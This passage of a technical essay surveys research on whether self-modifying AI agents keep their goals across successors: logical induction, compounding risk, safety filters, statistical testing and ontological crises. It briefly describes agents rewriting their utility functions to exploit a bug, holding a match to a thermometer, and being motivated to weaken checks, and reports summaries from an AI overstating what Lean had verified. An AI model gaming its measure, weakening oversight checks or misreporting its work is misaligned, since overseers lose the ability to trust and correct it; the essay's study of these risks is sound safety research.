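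The probabilities work like prices. A share in a sentence pays $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, so a probability of 60% means anyone can buy or sell the share for 60 cents. A trader is a strategy for buying and selling shares based on the prices so far. It must be efficient, meaning the time it takes to work out its trades for day *n* grows no faster than some fixed power of *n*. It must also adjust its orders smoothly as prices change.

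A trader exploits the market if its possible losses stay under some fixed limit while its possible profits grow without limit. The market is a logical inductor if no efficient trader exploits it.

Suppose a simple program prints an endless series of provable sentences whose proofs take years to appear, and the market keeps pricing them at 60 cents. A trader can buy one share, wait for the proof, collect $1 and buy the next. It never risks more than 60 cents and makes 40 cents each time, forever. A logical inductor doesn't allow this, so it must learn to price such sentences close to $1 long before the proofs arrive.

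The same reasoning shows that its beliefs settle down. If the price of a sentence kept swinging between 40 and 60 cents, a trader could buy low and sell high forever.

Garrabrant and colleagues give an algorithm that meets this standard. On day *n*, it combines the first *n* traders from a list of all efficient traders into a single weighted fund, with a limit on each one's losses. It then finds prices at which the fund can gain at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars, whatever turns out to be true. Such prices always exist because the traders adjust their orders smoothly as prices change. The fund's total gains are at most 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = $1, so no trader in it can make unlimited profits.

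New ways of predicting therefore arrive late in this model. If only trader 10,000 uses some pattern in the primes, it has no influence on prices before day 10,000. Afterwards it can profit from the pattern, including on old questions, and its profits move the prices. Garrabrant and colleagues consider this a weak solution to the problem of old evidence. It is weak because the algorithm finds new ideas only by going through every possible efficient method in turn, which tells us little about how to invent a good theory.

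A logical inductor's language contains all its sentences from the start and never grows, so the inductor never faces the astronomer's problem of having no words for a new theory. In *Seeking Collaborators*, Demski suggests letting new stocks enter the market to represent new concepts, but calls his ideas on this murky and speculative.

### What a logical inductor believes about its later beliefs

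Since a logical inductor can price sentences about any computation, it can price sentences about its own future prices. Let φₙ be the sentence under consideration on day *n*, drawn from a series that an efficient program can write out, and let *f*(*n*) be some later day. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that

$$P_n(\varphi_n) \approx E_n\bigl(P_{f(n)}(\varphi_n)\bigr),$$

where the difference between the two sides shrinks to zero as *n* grows. In other words, the inductor learns to set today's price equal to the price it expects later. If it kept pricing a sentence at 30 cents while correctly expecting a later price of 60 cents, traders could buy now and sell later.

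Their self-trust theorem goes further. Roughly,

$$P_{\text{now}}\bigl(\varphi \mid P_{\text{later}}(\varphi) > p\bigr) \gtrsim p,$$

where any shortfall again shrinks to zero. If you ask the inductor how likely φ is, supposing that it will later consider φ more than 95% likely, it will answer with at least about 95%, even if it considers φ unlikely today.

This has the same form as Total Trust, which uses an inequality where reflection requires an exact match. A companion theorem covers estimates of any quantity between 0 and 1, so a logical inductor comes close to totally trusting its later self, although it can't predict what that self will conclude.

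The exact statement is

$$E_n\bigl(\mathbb{1}(\varphi_n)\cdot \mathrm{Ind}_{\delta_n}(P_{f(n)}(\varphi_n) > p_n)\bigr) \gtrsim p_n \cdot E_n\bigl(\mathrm{Ind}_{\delta_n}(P_{f(n)}(\varphi_n) > p_n)\bigr).$$

Here 𝟙(φₙ) is 1 if φₙ is true and 0 if false. Ind is a softened test of whether the later probability exceeds *pₙ*. It is 0 up to *pₙ*, rises steadily to 1 over a narrow band of width δₙ, and stays there.

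The softening is there because of sentences such as "on day *f*(*n*), I will give this sentence less than 50%". If the later self gives it 50% or more, the sentence is false, but an agent that trusted its later self without exception would believe it anyway. A logical inductor avoids this mistake while still trusting its later self. It gives the sentence a very low probability conditional on the later probability being exactly 50%, but about 50% conditional on the later probability being extremely close to 50%, on one side or the other.

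Logical inductors also do better than proof-based agents at trusting formal systems. For any computable function *g*, an inductor that learns from the theorems of Peano arithmetic comes to believe that the system has no proof of a contradiction with *g*(*n*) or fewer symbols. It can come to trust a stronger system, such as the ZFC axioms of set theory, in the same way if that system is consistent. An agent that counts down through weaker and weaker systems can never come to trust a stronger one. The inductor never becomes certain that Peano arithmetic is free of contradictions for proofs of every length, but it can make sensible bets without that certainty.

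### What the theorem leaves out

The theorem describes what happens eventually, and nobody can calculate in general how long that takes. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that no algorithm can take any given theorem and compute a day by which a logical inductor will have recognized it.

To see why, suppose a program could give such a deadline for every sentence and every margin of error. You could then find out whether any sentence φ is provable by running two searches side by side. One looks for a proof of φ, and the other looks for a day after the deadline on which the price of φ is still too low. If φ is provable, the first search succeeds. If it isn't, the price of φ settles below $1, so the second search succeeds. This would give a general method for deciding what is provable, and logicians have known since the 1930s that no such method exists.

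An agent that has been learning for thirty years may know that it will trust its later beliefs in the limit, but have no idea whether thirty years is long enough.

A logical inductor's early beliefs can also be arbitrarily bad, because changing a market's prices on finitely many days doesn't affect whether it is a logical inductor. An agent could hold absurd beliefs for thirty years, then switch to the logical induction algorithm's prices and still meet the criterion. But the agent would use those early beliefs to choose its first successor.

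Logical induction is also only a theory of beliefs, and delegation requires a theory of actions. Garrabrant and colleagues state that their algorithm doesn't make decisions, even about which questions to think about next. A later self could have excellent beliefs and use them to pursue goals that its earlier self doesn't share.

*Seeking Collaborators* mentions a limited tiling result for agents that decide using logical induction. Results of this kind can be trivial if the agent discounts the future. If each day's utility counts for 90% as much as the previous day's, everything after day 100 makes up less than 0.003% of the total. A theorem that handing over to a successor on day *n* loses almost no utility when *n* is large would then be true of every successor, including a disastrous one. To be meaningful, the theorem has to measure the loss relative to the utility still available from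 day *n* onward.

### Knowing one's later selves and distrusting them

An agent can have accurate beliefs about its later selves and still fail to cooperate with them. *Agents Can Get Stuck in Self-distrusting Equilibria*, a post written in the MATS programme under Richard Ngo's mentorship, treats an agent as a series of selves, one for each step. Each self sees what the earlier ones did and has beliefs about what the later ones will do. They all want to maximize the same total reward over time, with later rewards counting for less.

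In one of the post's informal examples, Dean thinks of himself as hard-working. He would get more done if he went to bed early, but he doesn't believe tomorrow's Dean would use the morning well. So he works late, starts the next day tired and faces the same choice again.

A small calculation shows how stable a poor pattern of choices can be. Each day an agent chooses an option worth 0, 1 or 2 points, and each day's points count for 90% as much as the previous day's. The agent follows the rule "choose 1 if every earlier self chose 1, and otherwise choose 0". A self that follows the rule can expect 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10 points. If it chose 2 instead, it would get 2 points that day and nothing afterwards, because every later self would choose 0. Each self is therefore right to choose 1 and predicts its successors correctly, yet they would have earned 20 points if they had all chosen 2.

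More learning wouldn't help this agent, because its predictions are all correct. If it were wrong about how its successors would respond to a 2, it would never find out, because no self ever chooses 2. The tiling theorems exclude such cases by assuming Action Coordination.

The successors' threat may not be believable. Suppose one self chooses 2. Under the rule, the next self should choose 0, but it could get 2 points by breaking the rule too, even if every later self then chose 0. An agent that reconsidered its options each day would not carry out the punishment, and an agent clever enough to see this might escape the trap. The post raises this problem, but it also notes that people and institutions do punish when they no longer benefit from it, so a theory can't assume that such threats are empty.

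The post conjectures that agents escape through a shared identity. Someone who has stopped drinking may stay sober because sobriety has become part of who they are, without calculating how one drink would affect their predictions about themselves. If each self expects the others to respect the same simple picture of the agent, the selves can cooperate without modelling one another in detail. There is no theorem yet, and the current model includes beliefs about what later selves will do but not about what they will believe.

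### When one learner should trust another

A logical inductor trusts its later self partly because a single market connects them. Traders can buy at today's prices and sell at later ones, which removes any predictable gap between the two. A successor that is a separate system with its own market lacks this connection.

Demski is working on this case. For now, he has set aside the search for a perfect decision theory in favour of a model closer to what happens at AI companies. He models human progress and AI progress as two learners, both logical inductors.

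Two inductors that learn from the same theorem prover will eventually agree on every sentence that it proves or refutes. The betting criterion doesn't require them to agree on the rest, so one might settle at 90% and the other at 30% on a sentence that has no proof either way. The first inductor could check the second's record on questions that proofs have settled, but that wouldn't establish how far to trust the second on questions that will never be settled. Many moral questions may be of this kind, and part of Demski's motivation is to understand how people who are unsure of the answers should give an AI feedback on them.

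In *What comes with cheap math* (2026), Demski describes a project with Anson Berns that extends the results of *Deference Done Better* to logical inductors. They use the resulting formal standard of trustworthiness to test specific proposals. Berns has mostly looked for proposals that fail, and Demski for ones that succeed.

They have done most of the mathematics with Claude, Anthropic's AI model, and asked it to verify everything in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step of a proof. Demski reports that they have several times found large gaps between the claims in a summary and what Lean had verified. Lean also can't show whether a mathematical model describes the world well, and he now regards human judgment on that point as the bottleneck.

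Demski also lists what the model leaves out. It does not account for updatelessness, so its agents would refuse to pay in counterfactual mugging. It also does not account for self-fulfilling prophecies, where a prediction helps bring about the thing predicted. Finally, it addresses only whether an AI's training rewards the right things, not whether the trained system will pursue them.

The unsigned 2026 note *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* runs into the same difficulty. Its agent has the beliefs of a logical inductor, and the agent's average preference for modifying itself shrinks to zero. In the strongest version, the agent promises to keep trying every combination of actions, though more and more rarely. But all the proofs assume that the agent and its successor share one set of prices. The note leaves open what happens when the successor runs its own inductor,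 and suggests that the two might have to communicate.

Even with shared prices, the result concerns an average. Suppose the agent makes a serious mistake at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, with the step number doubling each time. In the first million steps it makes 20 mistakes, or about one per 50,000 steps, and the average number of mistakes per step keeps falling towards zero. But the mistakes never stop, and the total harm they do has no upper limit.

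## Checking that errors stay bounded as steps and capacity grow

Suppose that in an endless line of successors, each handover has a 1% chance of permanently losing the initial agent's goal. If the chances are independent, the goal has a probability of 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, of surviving 100 handovers, and about 0.004% of surviving 1,000. A theory that guaranteed 99% success at each handover would therefore guarantee almost nothing about later successors.

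The risk has to shrink from step to step, and it has to shrink fast enough. If the chances of failure are 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, the goal survives forever with probability one half. To see why, split each chance of survival into two fractions:

$$\left(1-\tfrac14\right)\left(1-\tfrac19\right)\left(1-\tfrac1{16}\right)\cdots=\left(\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac32\right)\left(\tfrac23\cdot\tfrac43\right)\left(\tfrac34\cdot\tfrac54\right)\cdots$$

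The 3/2 cancels the 2/3, the 4/3 cancels the 3/4, and so on. After *n* steps, only the first fraction, 1/2, and the last, (*n* + 2)/(*n* + 1), remain, and the last approaches 1 as *n* grows.

| Steps | Survival if the risk is always 1% | Survival if the risks are 1/2, 1/3, 1/4, … | Survival if the risks are 1/4, 1/9, 1/16, … |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 37% | 1% | 50.5% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 0.1% | 50.05% |
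| 1,000,000 | practically 0 | 0.0001% | 50.00005% |

In the middle column the risk falls towards zero, but the goal is still certain to be lost eventually. For independent risks below 100%, the goal's chance of surviving forever is above zero exactly when the risks add up to a finite total. The risks in the last column add up to about 0.64, while the sum for the middle column, 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + …, grows without limit.

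A test with a fixed number of steps can't detect this problem. A builder who tolerates a 5% risk over 1,000 steps can accept a constant failure rate of 1 in 20,000 per step. At that rate, the goal has less than a 1% chance of surviving 100,000 steps. A lower constant rate would keep the risk within 5% for longer, but any constant rate above zero exceeds that limit after enough steps.

The long-run odds are better if someone can repair a failure. Suppose the goal has a 1% chance of being lost at each step, and an overseer has a 10% chance of restoring it at each later step. In the long run, the goal is missing about 9% of the time. That may be tolerable, but once an agent has become its later self, the earlier self no longer exists to make repairs.

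### Perfectly rational agents and nearly rational ones

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that intelligent systems will try to preserve their goals, because a goal is more likely to be achieved if later versions of the system also pursue it. In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016), Everitt, Filan and colleagues made this argument precise and found where it fails.

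At each step in the model, the agent chooses an action in the world and the policy that will make its next choice. It can leave itself unchanged by choosing its current policy again. Each step earns between 0 and 1 point and counts γ times as much as the step before, where γ is below 1. The agent can therefore earn at most 1/(1 − γ) points in total, which is 10 points if γ is 0.9.

Whether this freedom is dangerous depends on how the agent evaluates the future. Everitt and colleagues imagine a chess-playing agent that finds a bug in its text interface that lets it replace its utility function with one that always returns the maximum value.

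A "hedonistic" agent judges each future moment by the utility function it will have then, so it exploits the bug and no longer needs to win at chess. An "ignorant" agent uses its present utility function but predicts the future as if its present policy would keep making its choices. It is indifferent to exploiting the bug, so it may ruin itself by accident. A "realistic" agent also uses its present utility function, but it accounts for the new policy making the later choices. It leaves the bug alone because exploiting it would make its later self play worse chess.

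If a realistic agent's first policy is optimal, every policy it later adopts chooses actions that are just as good by the original utility function. The proof considers a new policy that would do worse after something the agent might observe. Adopting that policy would be worth strictly less than keeping the old one, so an optimal agent won't adopt it. The same argument applies at every later step, so the loss stays at zero, which is the tightest possible bound.

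The theorem assumes that the agent knows exactly what each modification would do, and that its beliefs and utility function don't depend on which modifications it has made. It also covers only situations the agent can reach. But the assumption that matters most here is that the first policy is optimal, which no embedded agent can count on.

Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, keep the same model and make the agent slightly imperfect in one of four ways. The table gives the most future value each agent could lose, as seen from step *t*. The examples use γ = 0.9 and, in the first three rows, an error ε of 0.01.

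| Imperfection | Bound on the loss | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's choices are worth up to ε less than the best ones | min(ε/γᵗ⁻¹, 1/(1 − γ)) | 0.01 points at step 1, 0.1 at step 23, all 10 from step 67 |
| Its utility function is wrong by up to ε | 2ε/(1 − γ) | 0.2 points at any step |
| Its beliefs about the next observation are wrong by up to ε | 2/(1 − γ) − 2/(1 − γ(1 − ε)) | 1.7 points at any step |
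| It is too impatient, and the right discount factor is γ\* | about (2γ\*ᵏ − 1)/(1 − γ\*), where γᵏ = ½ | 87 of 100 points at any step, if γ\* = 0.99 |

Only the first loss grows with time. An agent with a slightly wrong utility function but perfect judgment regards any further change to that function as a change for the worse, so its original error doesn't grow over successive modifications. The resulting loss can still be large, as the impatient agent shows.

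An agent with imperfect judgment can get worse because its plan only has to be nearly optimal as seen from the start. With γ = 0.9, losing all 10 points from step 67 onwards lowers the value at step 1 by only 10 × 0.9⁶⁶, or just under 0.01 points. An agent could therefore act perfectly for 66 steps, earn nothing afterwards, and still be within 0.01 of optimal. Tětek and colleagues construct such an agent as a chain of policies in which each policy appoints the next, and every policy from a certain point on chooses the wrong action.

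Better judgment helps little, since reducing ε by a factor of ten delays the total loss by only 22 steps. Greater patience delays the loss longer but doesn't prevent it. With γ = 0.99 and the same error relative to the maximum, the total loss occurs after nearly 700 steps.

Setting ε to zero makes the first bound zero at every step, which is how Tětek and colleagues recover the theorem for perfectly rational agents. At any fixed step, the loss shrinks to zero as the agent's judgment improves. But for any fixed error above zero, the worst case eventually becomes a total loss, so the theorem doesn't imply that a nearly perfect agent is nearly safe over unlimited steps.

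These are worst cases, and Tětek and colleagues don't predict that every such agent will do this badly. Part of the effect comes from discounting. Even an agent that couldn't modify itself would look nearly optimal from the start if it followed a fixed policy of acting well for 66 steps and badly afterwards. Tětek and colleagues get a constant loss for agents of this kind because they require them to choose nearly optimally in every situation. Self-modification matters because it can replace a procedure that meets this requirement with one that doesn't.

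How serious this is depends on why the agent discounts the future. If the initial agent really cares that little about step 67, it has lost almost nothing by its own standards. If its designers added the discount only to make planning easier, they would regard this outcome as a disaster. The second case seems closer to robust delegation, because someone who hands over a goal for thirty years presumably cares what happens in the last year.

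### Filtering proposed changes

An agent whose judgment is imperfect could check each proposed change before adopting it. Scrivens (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, asks what such a filter would have to achieve over unlimited steps. Let δ*ₙ* be the chance that the filter accepts the change at step *n* if that change is unsafe, and let TPR*ₙ* (the true positive rate) be the chance that it accepts the change if it is safe. Scrivens sets two conditions:

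$$\sum_{n=1}^{\infty}\delta_n<\infty \qquad\text{and}\qquad \sum_{n=1}^{\infty}\mathrm{TPR}_n=\infty.$$

The first condition keeps the total risk finite, as in the last column of the survival table. The second requires the filter to accept an unlimited number of improvements, which rules out a filter that stays safe by rejecting everything.

The two conditions conflict when the filter is a classifier, meaning that it accepts or rejects a change according to some measured features, and safe and unsafe changes can have the same features. Let *L*(*x*) be how many times more common the features *x* are among safe changes than among unsafe ones. If *A* is the set of features the filter accepts and *P*⁻ is the distribution of features among unsafe changes, a standard inequality due to Hölder gives, for any α > 1,

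$$\mathrm{TPR}=\int_A L\,dP^- \;\le\; \Bigl(\int L^{\alpha}\,dP^-\Bigr)^{1/\alpha} P^-(A)^{1-1/\alpha} \;=\; C\,\delta^{\beta},$$

where β = 1 − 1/α is less than 1. The constant *C* depends on how much the two distributions overlap, and the bound is useful only when *C* is finite. A filter that lets through almost no unsafe changes must then let through few safe ones.

Suppose the filter gives each change a score that follows a bell curve, and safe changes score one standard deviation higher on average than unsafe ones. With α = 3, the bound becomes TPR ≤ 2.72 × δ^(2/3). If the risks are again 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, the bounds on TPR add up to about 7. So even if the filter received a safe change at every step forever, it would accept at most about seven on average.

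Scrivens also calculates the best result over a fixed number of steps. For a million steps and a total risk of 1, it is best to spread the risk evenly, at one in a million per step. To accept only one unsafe change in a million, the filter has to set its threshold 4.75 standard deviations above the average unsafe score. That is 3.75 above the average safe score, and only 87 safe changes in a million score that high. So the filter gets at most about 87 units of utility, one for each safe change it accepts. Even with this threshold, if every proposal were unsafe, the filter would have only about a 37% chance of never accepting one.

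Scrivens compares this with a verifier, which accepts a change only if it can prove the change is safe. A sound verifier that recognizes half of the safe changes gets 500,000 units with no risk.

The impossibility result applies only when the risk falls at least as fast as a power law, *c*/*nᵖ* with *p* above 1. Risks that fall more slowly, such as 1/(*n* ln² *n*), can still have a finite total, and Scrivens accepts that the best classifier may then meet both conditions. However, the limit for a fixed number of steps still applies. With the same overlap and a total risk of 1, a trillion steps yield at most about 800 accepted changes. Such a filter could pass the unbounded test in principle, but it would be too slow to use in practice.

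A filter can fail by accepting unsafe changes or by rejecting every change, and experiments show both. Scrivens (2026), in *Empirical Validation of the Classification–Verification Dichotomy for AI Safety Gates*, tested 18 classifiers on a small neural network that steers a simulated robot around obstacles. One filter, trained only once, accepted 37% of unsafe changes on average over 500 steps. Another, retrained during the run, rejected every change after step 42. In three other simulated robots, the average scores of safe and unsafe changes were less than a tenth of a standard deviation apart. With a gap that small, the best possible filter would accept fewer than two safe changes in a million steps for a total risk of 1.

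### Collecting more evidence

If safe and unsafe changes overlap because the measurements are noisy, a filter can reduce the overlap by measuring each change more times. Averaging 100 independent measurements makes the noise ten times smaller, so two groups that were one standard deviation apart are now ten apart. A filter that lets through one in a million unsafe changes then accepts practically every safe one. More measurements don't help if some unsafe changes have exactly the same measured features as safe ones.

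Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, use this kind of evidence in place of the proofs that Schmidhuber's Gödel machine required. Their system tests each proposed change on fresh data and adopts it only if the data show an improvement. The *k*-th test may wrongly approve a change with probability of at most

$$\alpha_k=\frac{\delta}{k(k+1)}=\delta\left(\frac1k-\frac1{k+1}\right).$$

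These probabilities add up to δ. With δ = 5%, the first test may use 2.5%, the second 0.83% and the third 0.42%. The chance of *ever* adopting a change that isn't an improvement is then at most 5%, however many changes the system tries and whether or not the tests are independent.

Stricter tests need more data, but not much more. Suppose a change raises a score by 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the system should have a 90% chance of detecting it. By Wu and colleagues' formula, about 2,400 samples are enough for the first test, 6,300 for the thousandth and 9,900 for the millionth.

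The main drawback is that smaller improvements take more data to detect. A score with a maximum of 1 can rise by 0.1 at most ten times, so an endless series of improvements has to include smaller and smaller ones. Detecting an improvement of 0.001 takes 10,000 times as much data as detecting one of 0.1. The method can keep the total risk finite over unlimited steps, but Wu and colleagues don't claim that it will keep finding improvements.

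Still, testing seems much better than no control. In one experiment, a program repeatedly adjusted a numerical integration method and adopted any change that looked better on eight sample tasks. In 76.5% of 2,000 runs, the program took no more than 40 rounds to adopt a change that brought no improvement.

But such a test, like any record of good results, can't certify a permanent change to the agent. Wu and colleagues also measure improvement on a fixed objective, which is narrower than comparing the agent's whole future with and without the change, as the Gödel machine does.

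### Verifying a small region, then moving it

Scrivens's verifier avoids statistical error by checking how far a new controller is from one that has already passed a full safety check with a margin. For example, the original controller might always keep the robot at least a distance *m* from any obstacle. If changing the controller's parameters by one unit can shift the robot's path by at most *L*, then any controller within a distance of *m*/*L* from the original is also safe. The verifier accepts exactly the controllers within this distance.

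In the robot experiment, *m* was 0.326 and *L* was 44.57, so the ball had a radius of about 0.0073. The verifier accepted all 500 changes, and none was unsafe. But Scrivens had made those changes about 30 times smaller than the ones in the classifier tests. A typical change in those tests moved the parameters by about 0.155, or 21 times the radius of the ball, so the verifier would have rejected nearly all of them.

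The verifier's 500,000 units are also less impressive than they sound, because Scrivens counts accepted changes, regardless of how much they achieve. An agent could make a million safe changes inside one ball and end up almost where it started. When Scrivens searched the ball for better controllers, performance rose by about 3%. A single ball formally meets both conditions but excludes the far more capable successor we care about.

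To go further, the system can move to the best controller it has found, rerun the full safety check on that controller and draw a new ball around it. In a simulated robot arm, ten such moves produced a clear improvement with no unsafe changes. Scrivens also tried the method on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a language model with 7.6 billion parameters. Over 200 training steps, the model moved 234 times the radius of a single ball, through 42 new balls, and Scrivens detected no safety violations.

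For the language model, however, Scrivens could only estimate *L*, and multiplied the estimate by five to be cautious. If each new ball had an independent 1% chance of relying on a bad estimate, the probability that all 42 were sound would be only 66%, and it would fall to zero over unlimited moves. The method avoids this compounding only if each full check is itself a proof, or if the chance of error per check shrinks fast enough.

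The full check must also remain possible as the agent grows. For the first robot, the check covered 100 pairs of starting points and targets. An agent that learns for years will face situations that aren't on any such list, and a proof that covers only the listed pairs doesn't apply to them.

### Letting capacity grow with the data

So far the number of steps has grown, but the agent's capability has increased only a little. *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2025) studies a learner that can expand the set of rules it can express. It proves a result that at first seems to refute the whole requirement.

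The example learner sorts numbers between −1 and 1 into two groups by computing a polynomial of each number and using the sign of the result. A polynomial of degree 1 can split the line at only one point, and each additional degree allows one more split. After each round of training, the learner raises the degree by one if this seems to improve its results.

A polynomial of higher degree can always fit the training examples at least as well as one of lower degree. With 100 examples at different points, polynomials of degree 99 can fit any labels, even ones chosen by coin toss. With such random labels, the learner would get every training example right but be right only half the time on new ones.

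The usual measure of this flexibility is the VC dimension, the largest number of points that a set of rules can label in every possible way. For these polynomials it is the degree plus one. Wang and colleagues prove that the learner keeps its learning guarantee if and only if the set of all rules it could ever reach by modifying itself has a finite VC dimension.

The guarantee is PAC ("probably approximately correct") learning. For any margin of error and any degree of confidence, there must be a fixed number of examples that is enough whatever process generates the data. Given that many examples, the learner must come within the margin of the best rule in the collection, with at least the chosen confidence.

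One direction of the proof uses a standard bound for a collection of fixed VC dimension. In the other direction, if the dimension is infinite, then for any number of examples, the collection can label some much larger set of points in every possible way. The examples then give no information about the labels of the unseen points in that set, so the learner has to guess them.

The limit on capacity has to apply to everything the learner can reach, not just to each version of it. For example, a version that contains only one polynomial has a VC dimension of zero, but a million such versions might contain a million different polynomials.

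An agent that can become arbitrarily capable seems to need unlimited capacity. If it does, the theorem implies that it cannot have this learning guarantee, so the requirement may seem impossible to meet.

Suppose capacity may grow without limit, but more slowly than the data. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the error of a learner with *m* examples and capacity *K* is within about √(*K*/*m*) of the error of the best rule it can currently express. The table compares three ways of setting *K*, all of which allow a capacity of 100 at 10,000 examples.

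| Examples | Gap if *K* stays at 100 | Gap if *K* = √*m* | Gap if *K* = *m*/100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁴ | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 10⁸ | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.1 |
| 10¹² | 0.00001 | 0.001 | 0.1 |

When capacity is the square root of the sample size, it grows without limit, but the gap still shrinks towards zero. With a trillion examples, the learner has a capacity of a million and a gap of about 0.001. In the last column, capacity grows as fast as the data, and the gap does not shrink towards zero.

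This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the table compares the learner with the best rule it can currently express, while PAC learning compares it with the best rule it could ever reach. If the true rule has degree 9,999, a learner with 10,000 examples can't represent it, and under the square-root schedule it needs 100 million. The learner can eventually represent any polynomial, but higher degrees require more examples, so no fixed number is enough for all of them.

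Learning theorists have long used this kind of guarantee. In structural risk minimization, a textbook method that goes back to Vladimir Vapnik, the learner orders sets of rules from simple to complex and moves to a more complex set only when it has enough data to support it. The number of examples it needs depends on how complex the right rule is.

Wang and colleagues also allow capacity to grow. Their proposed two-gate safeguard lets the learner adopt a change only if it improves results on separate data by some margin and the new rules fit within a capacity limit *K*(*m*), where *m* is the number of examples. They say that if *K*(*m*) grows with *m*, the result is "a sequence of finite-sample guarantees" rather than a single PAC guarantee. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2026) later describes the condition as keeping the reachable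 rules "bounded relative to the available data".

The theorem rules out one sample size that works for every level of capability, but the requirement is only for a single account that covers every level. The square-root rule is such an account for this narrow problem, because the same formula and proof apply to every value of *m*.

Each guarantee holds only with high probability, so the small risks of failure could still add up over a sequence of guarantees. Wu and colleagues use a schedule that limits the total risk. If the learner sets a new capacity limit each time its data double, and the *k*-th guarantee may fail with probability α*ₖ* = 0.05/[*k*(*k* + 1)], then all the guarantees hold together with a probability of at least 95%. The extra certainty adds ln(1/α*ₖ*) to the capacity *K* in the bound. At the twentieth doubling, with about a million examples, that adds 9 to a capacity of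 about 1,000.

I think this answers the apparent refutation, but the answer has limits. The bound covers only the gap between the learner's rule and the best rule it can express, so a learner with slightly more capacity might find a much better one. The bound also assumes all the examples come independently from one unchanging source. An agent that acts for years changes the world it is learning from, and Wang and colleagues say their guarantees would then need different mathematics.

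The bound also depends on the number of examples but not on thinking time. An agent that becomes more capable by reasoning longer about the same data therefore gets no extra capacity under the square-root rule.

It also matters which examples we count. Suppose an agent has made a trillion observations of the world but has only 10,000 human judgments about which outcomes are good. A capacity of a million is modest compared with the observations but far too large for the judgments, since the bound on the gap is then √(10⁶/10⁴) = 10 and a gap can't be more than 1. Such an agent could predict the world very well and have no guarantee about what people want. In their later paper, Wang and colleagues describe a similar danger, in which a system learns each human correction as a special case and doesn't change its general behavior.

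### Keeping the checks in place

Each of these safeguards has a part that the agent may not change. Wu and colleagues put the tests, the test data and the record of how much of the allowed risk has been used in a protected layer. Wang and colleagues say their two gates work only if the gates stay fixed or every change to them preserves the limit on capacity. They point out that an agent has a motive to weaken a limit that blocks changes it wants, and they don't claim to have solved this problem.

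A fixed check can sometimes keep working however much the agent grows. Counting examples and comparing the square root of that number with a capacity limit is no harder for a more capable learner, provided someone can still measure its capacity. Wang and colleagues call finding such measures an open practical problem, especially when an agent changes several parts of itself at once.

If the agent may replace the check, the new check is a successor too, and the agent needs a reason to trust it. An agent that relies on proof then faces the Löbian obstacle again. If the check must never change, the initial agent has to choose a measure of success that will still be right when its successor is far more intelligent. The guarantee of steady improvement from Wu and colleagues holds only while the system keeps using the same measure, and it covers only the score on that measure. A higher score may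 no longer be what the initial agent wanted.

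## Checking that the goal survives new concepts and stronger optimization

A measure of success can stop matching the goal behind it in two ways. The successor may start describing the world in terms that make the goal unclear. Or it may search so hard for high scores that it finds the rare options where the score is wrong.

### When the goal refers to things that drop out of the model

*Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) describes an agent whose goal is to keep a room at a certain temperature. Its programmers taught it classical physics and defined temperature by the movement of atoms. Later it learns quantum mechanics, in which atoms are not clearly defined objects, and its new model may not include atoms at all. The agent still has the same goal, but it can't tell which plans would achieve it. This is an example of an ontological crisis. An agent's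 ontology is its model of the world, including the kinds of things it takes to exist.

De Blanc defines the goal in terms of the world and looks for a way to translate it into the agent's new concepts. Defining the goal by sensor readings would avoid the need for translation, because the list of possible readings stays the same whatever the agent believes. But if the builder wants a warm room, an agent whose goal is only a thermometer reading could hold a match under the thermometer instead of heating the room.

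He considers an old model, O₀, and a new one, O₁, each with a finite number of hidden states. When the agent acts, the model moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend on the action and the previous state. The new state then determines the probabilities of the sensor readings. Both models have the same actions and readings, but the programmer has assigned a utility only to the states of O₀.

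The translation is a map φ from each new state to a probability distribution over old states. A new state is worth the average utility of the old states it maps to. To find φ, de Blanc also looks for a map in the other direction, which he writes φ⁻¹ although it may not be a true inverse. With a good pair of maps, you can translate a state from either model into the other, predict the effect of an action there, translate the result back, and get roughly what the first model predicts directly.

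Write *Tᵢˣ* for the table of transition probabilities for action *x* in model *i*, and *Aᵢ* for the table of sensor probabilities. *D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how badly one probability distribution approximates another. The maps should make this total as small as possible:

$$\sum_x D\bigl(T_1^x \,\|\, \phi^{-1}T_0^x\phi\bigr) + D\bigl(A_1 \,\|\, A_0\phi\bigr) + \sum_x D\bigl(T_0^x \,\|\, \phi T_1^x\phi^{-1}\bigr) + D\bigl(A_0 \,\|\, A_1\phi^{-1}\bigr).$$

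De Blanc tried this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four squares and then discovers there are five. It can step left or right and can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end. The table shows the map his program found, with the translated value of that goal. The last column applies the same map to a different goal, standing on the third square of the original four-square corridor.

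| Square in the new corridor | Matching square in the old one | Value if the goal was the right end | Value if the goal was the third square |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about equally | 0 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

The old right end maps to the new right end, as anyone would expect. The third square is harder to map because it was both two steps from the left end and one step from the right end, and in the new corridor those are different squares. The map gives full value to the square next to the right end. If the programmer chose the third square because there was a power socket two steps from the left end, the agent now prefers the wrong place. The programmer never had to decide between the two descriptions, so the old utility function doesn't determine which new square is correct.

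De Blanc calls his method ad hoc and says it would take too much computation for large models. Even for these corridors, his search found several different solutions, and he used the best of ten runs. The method also doesn't cover an agent that gets new sensors, as an agent that learns for years surely will.

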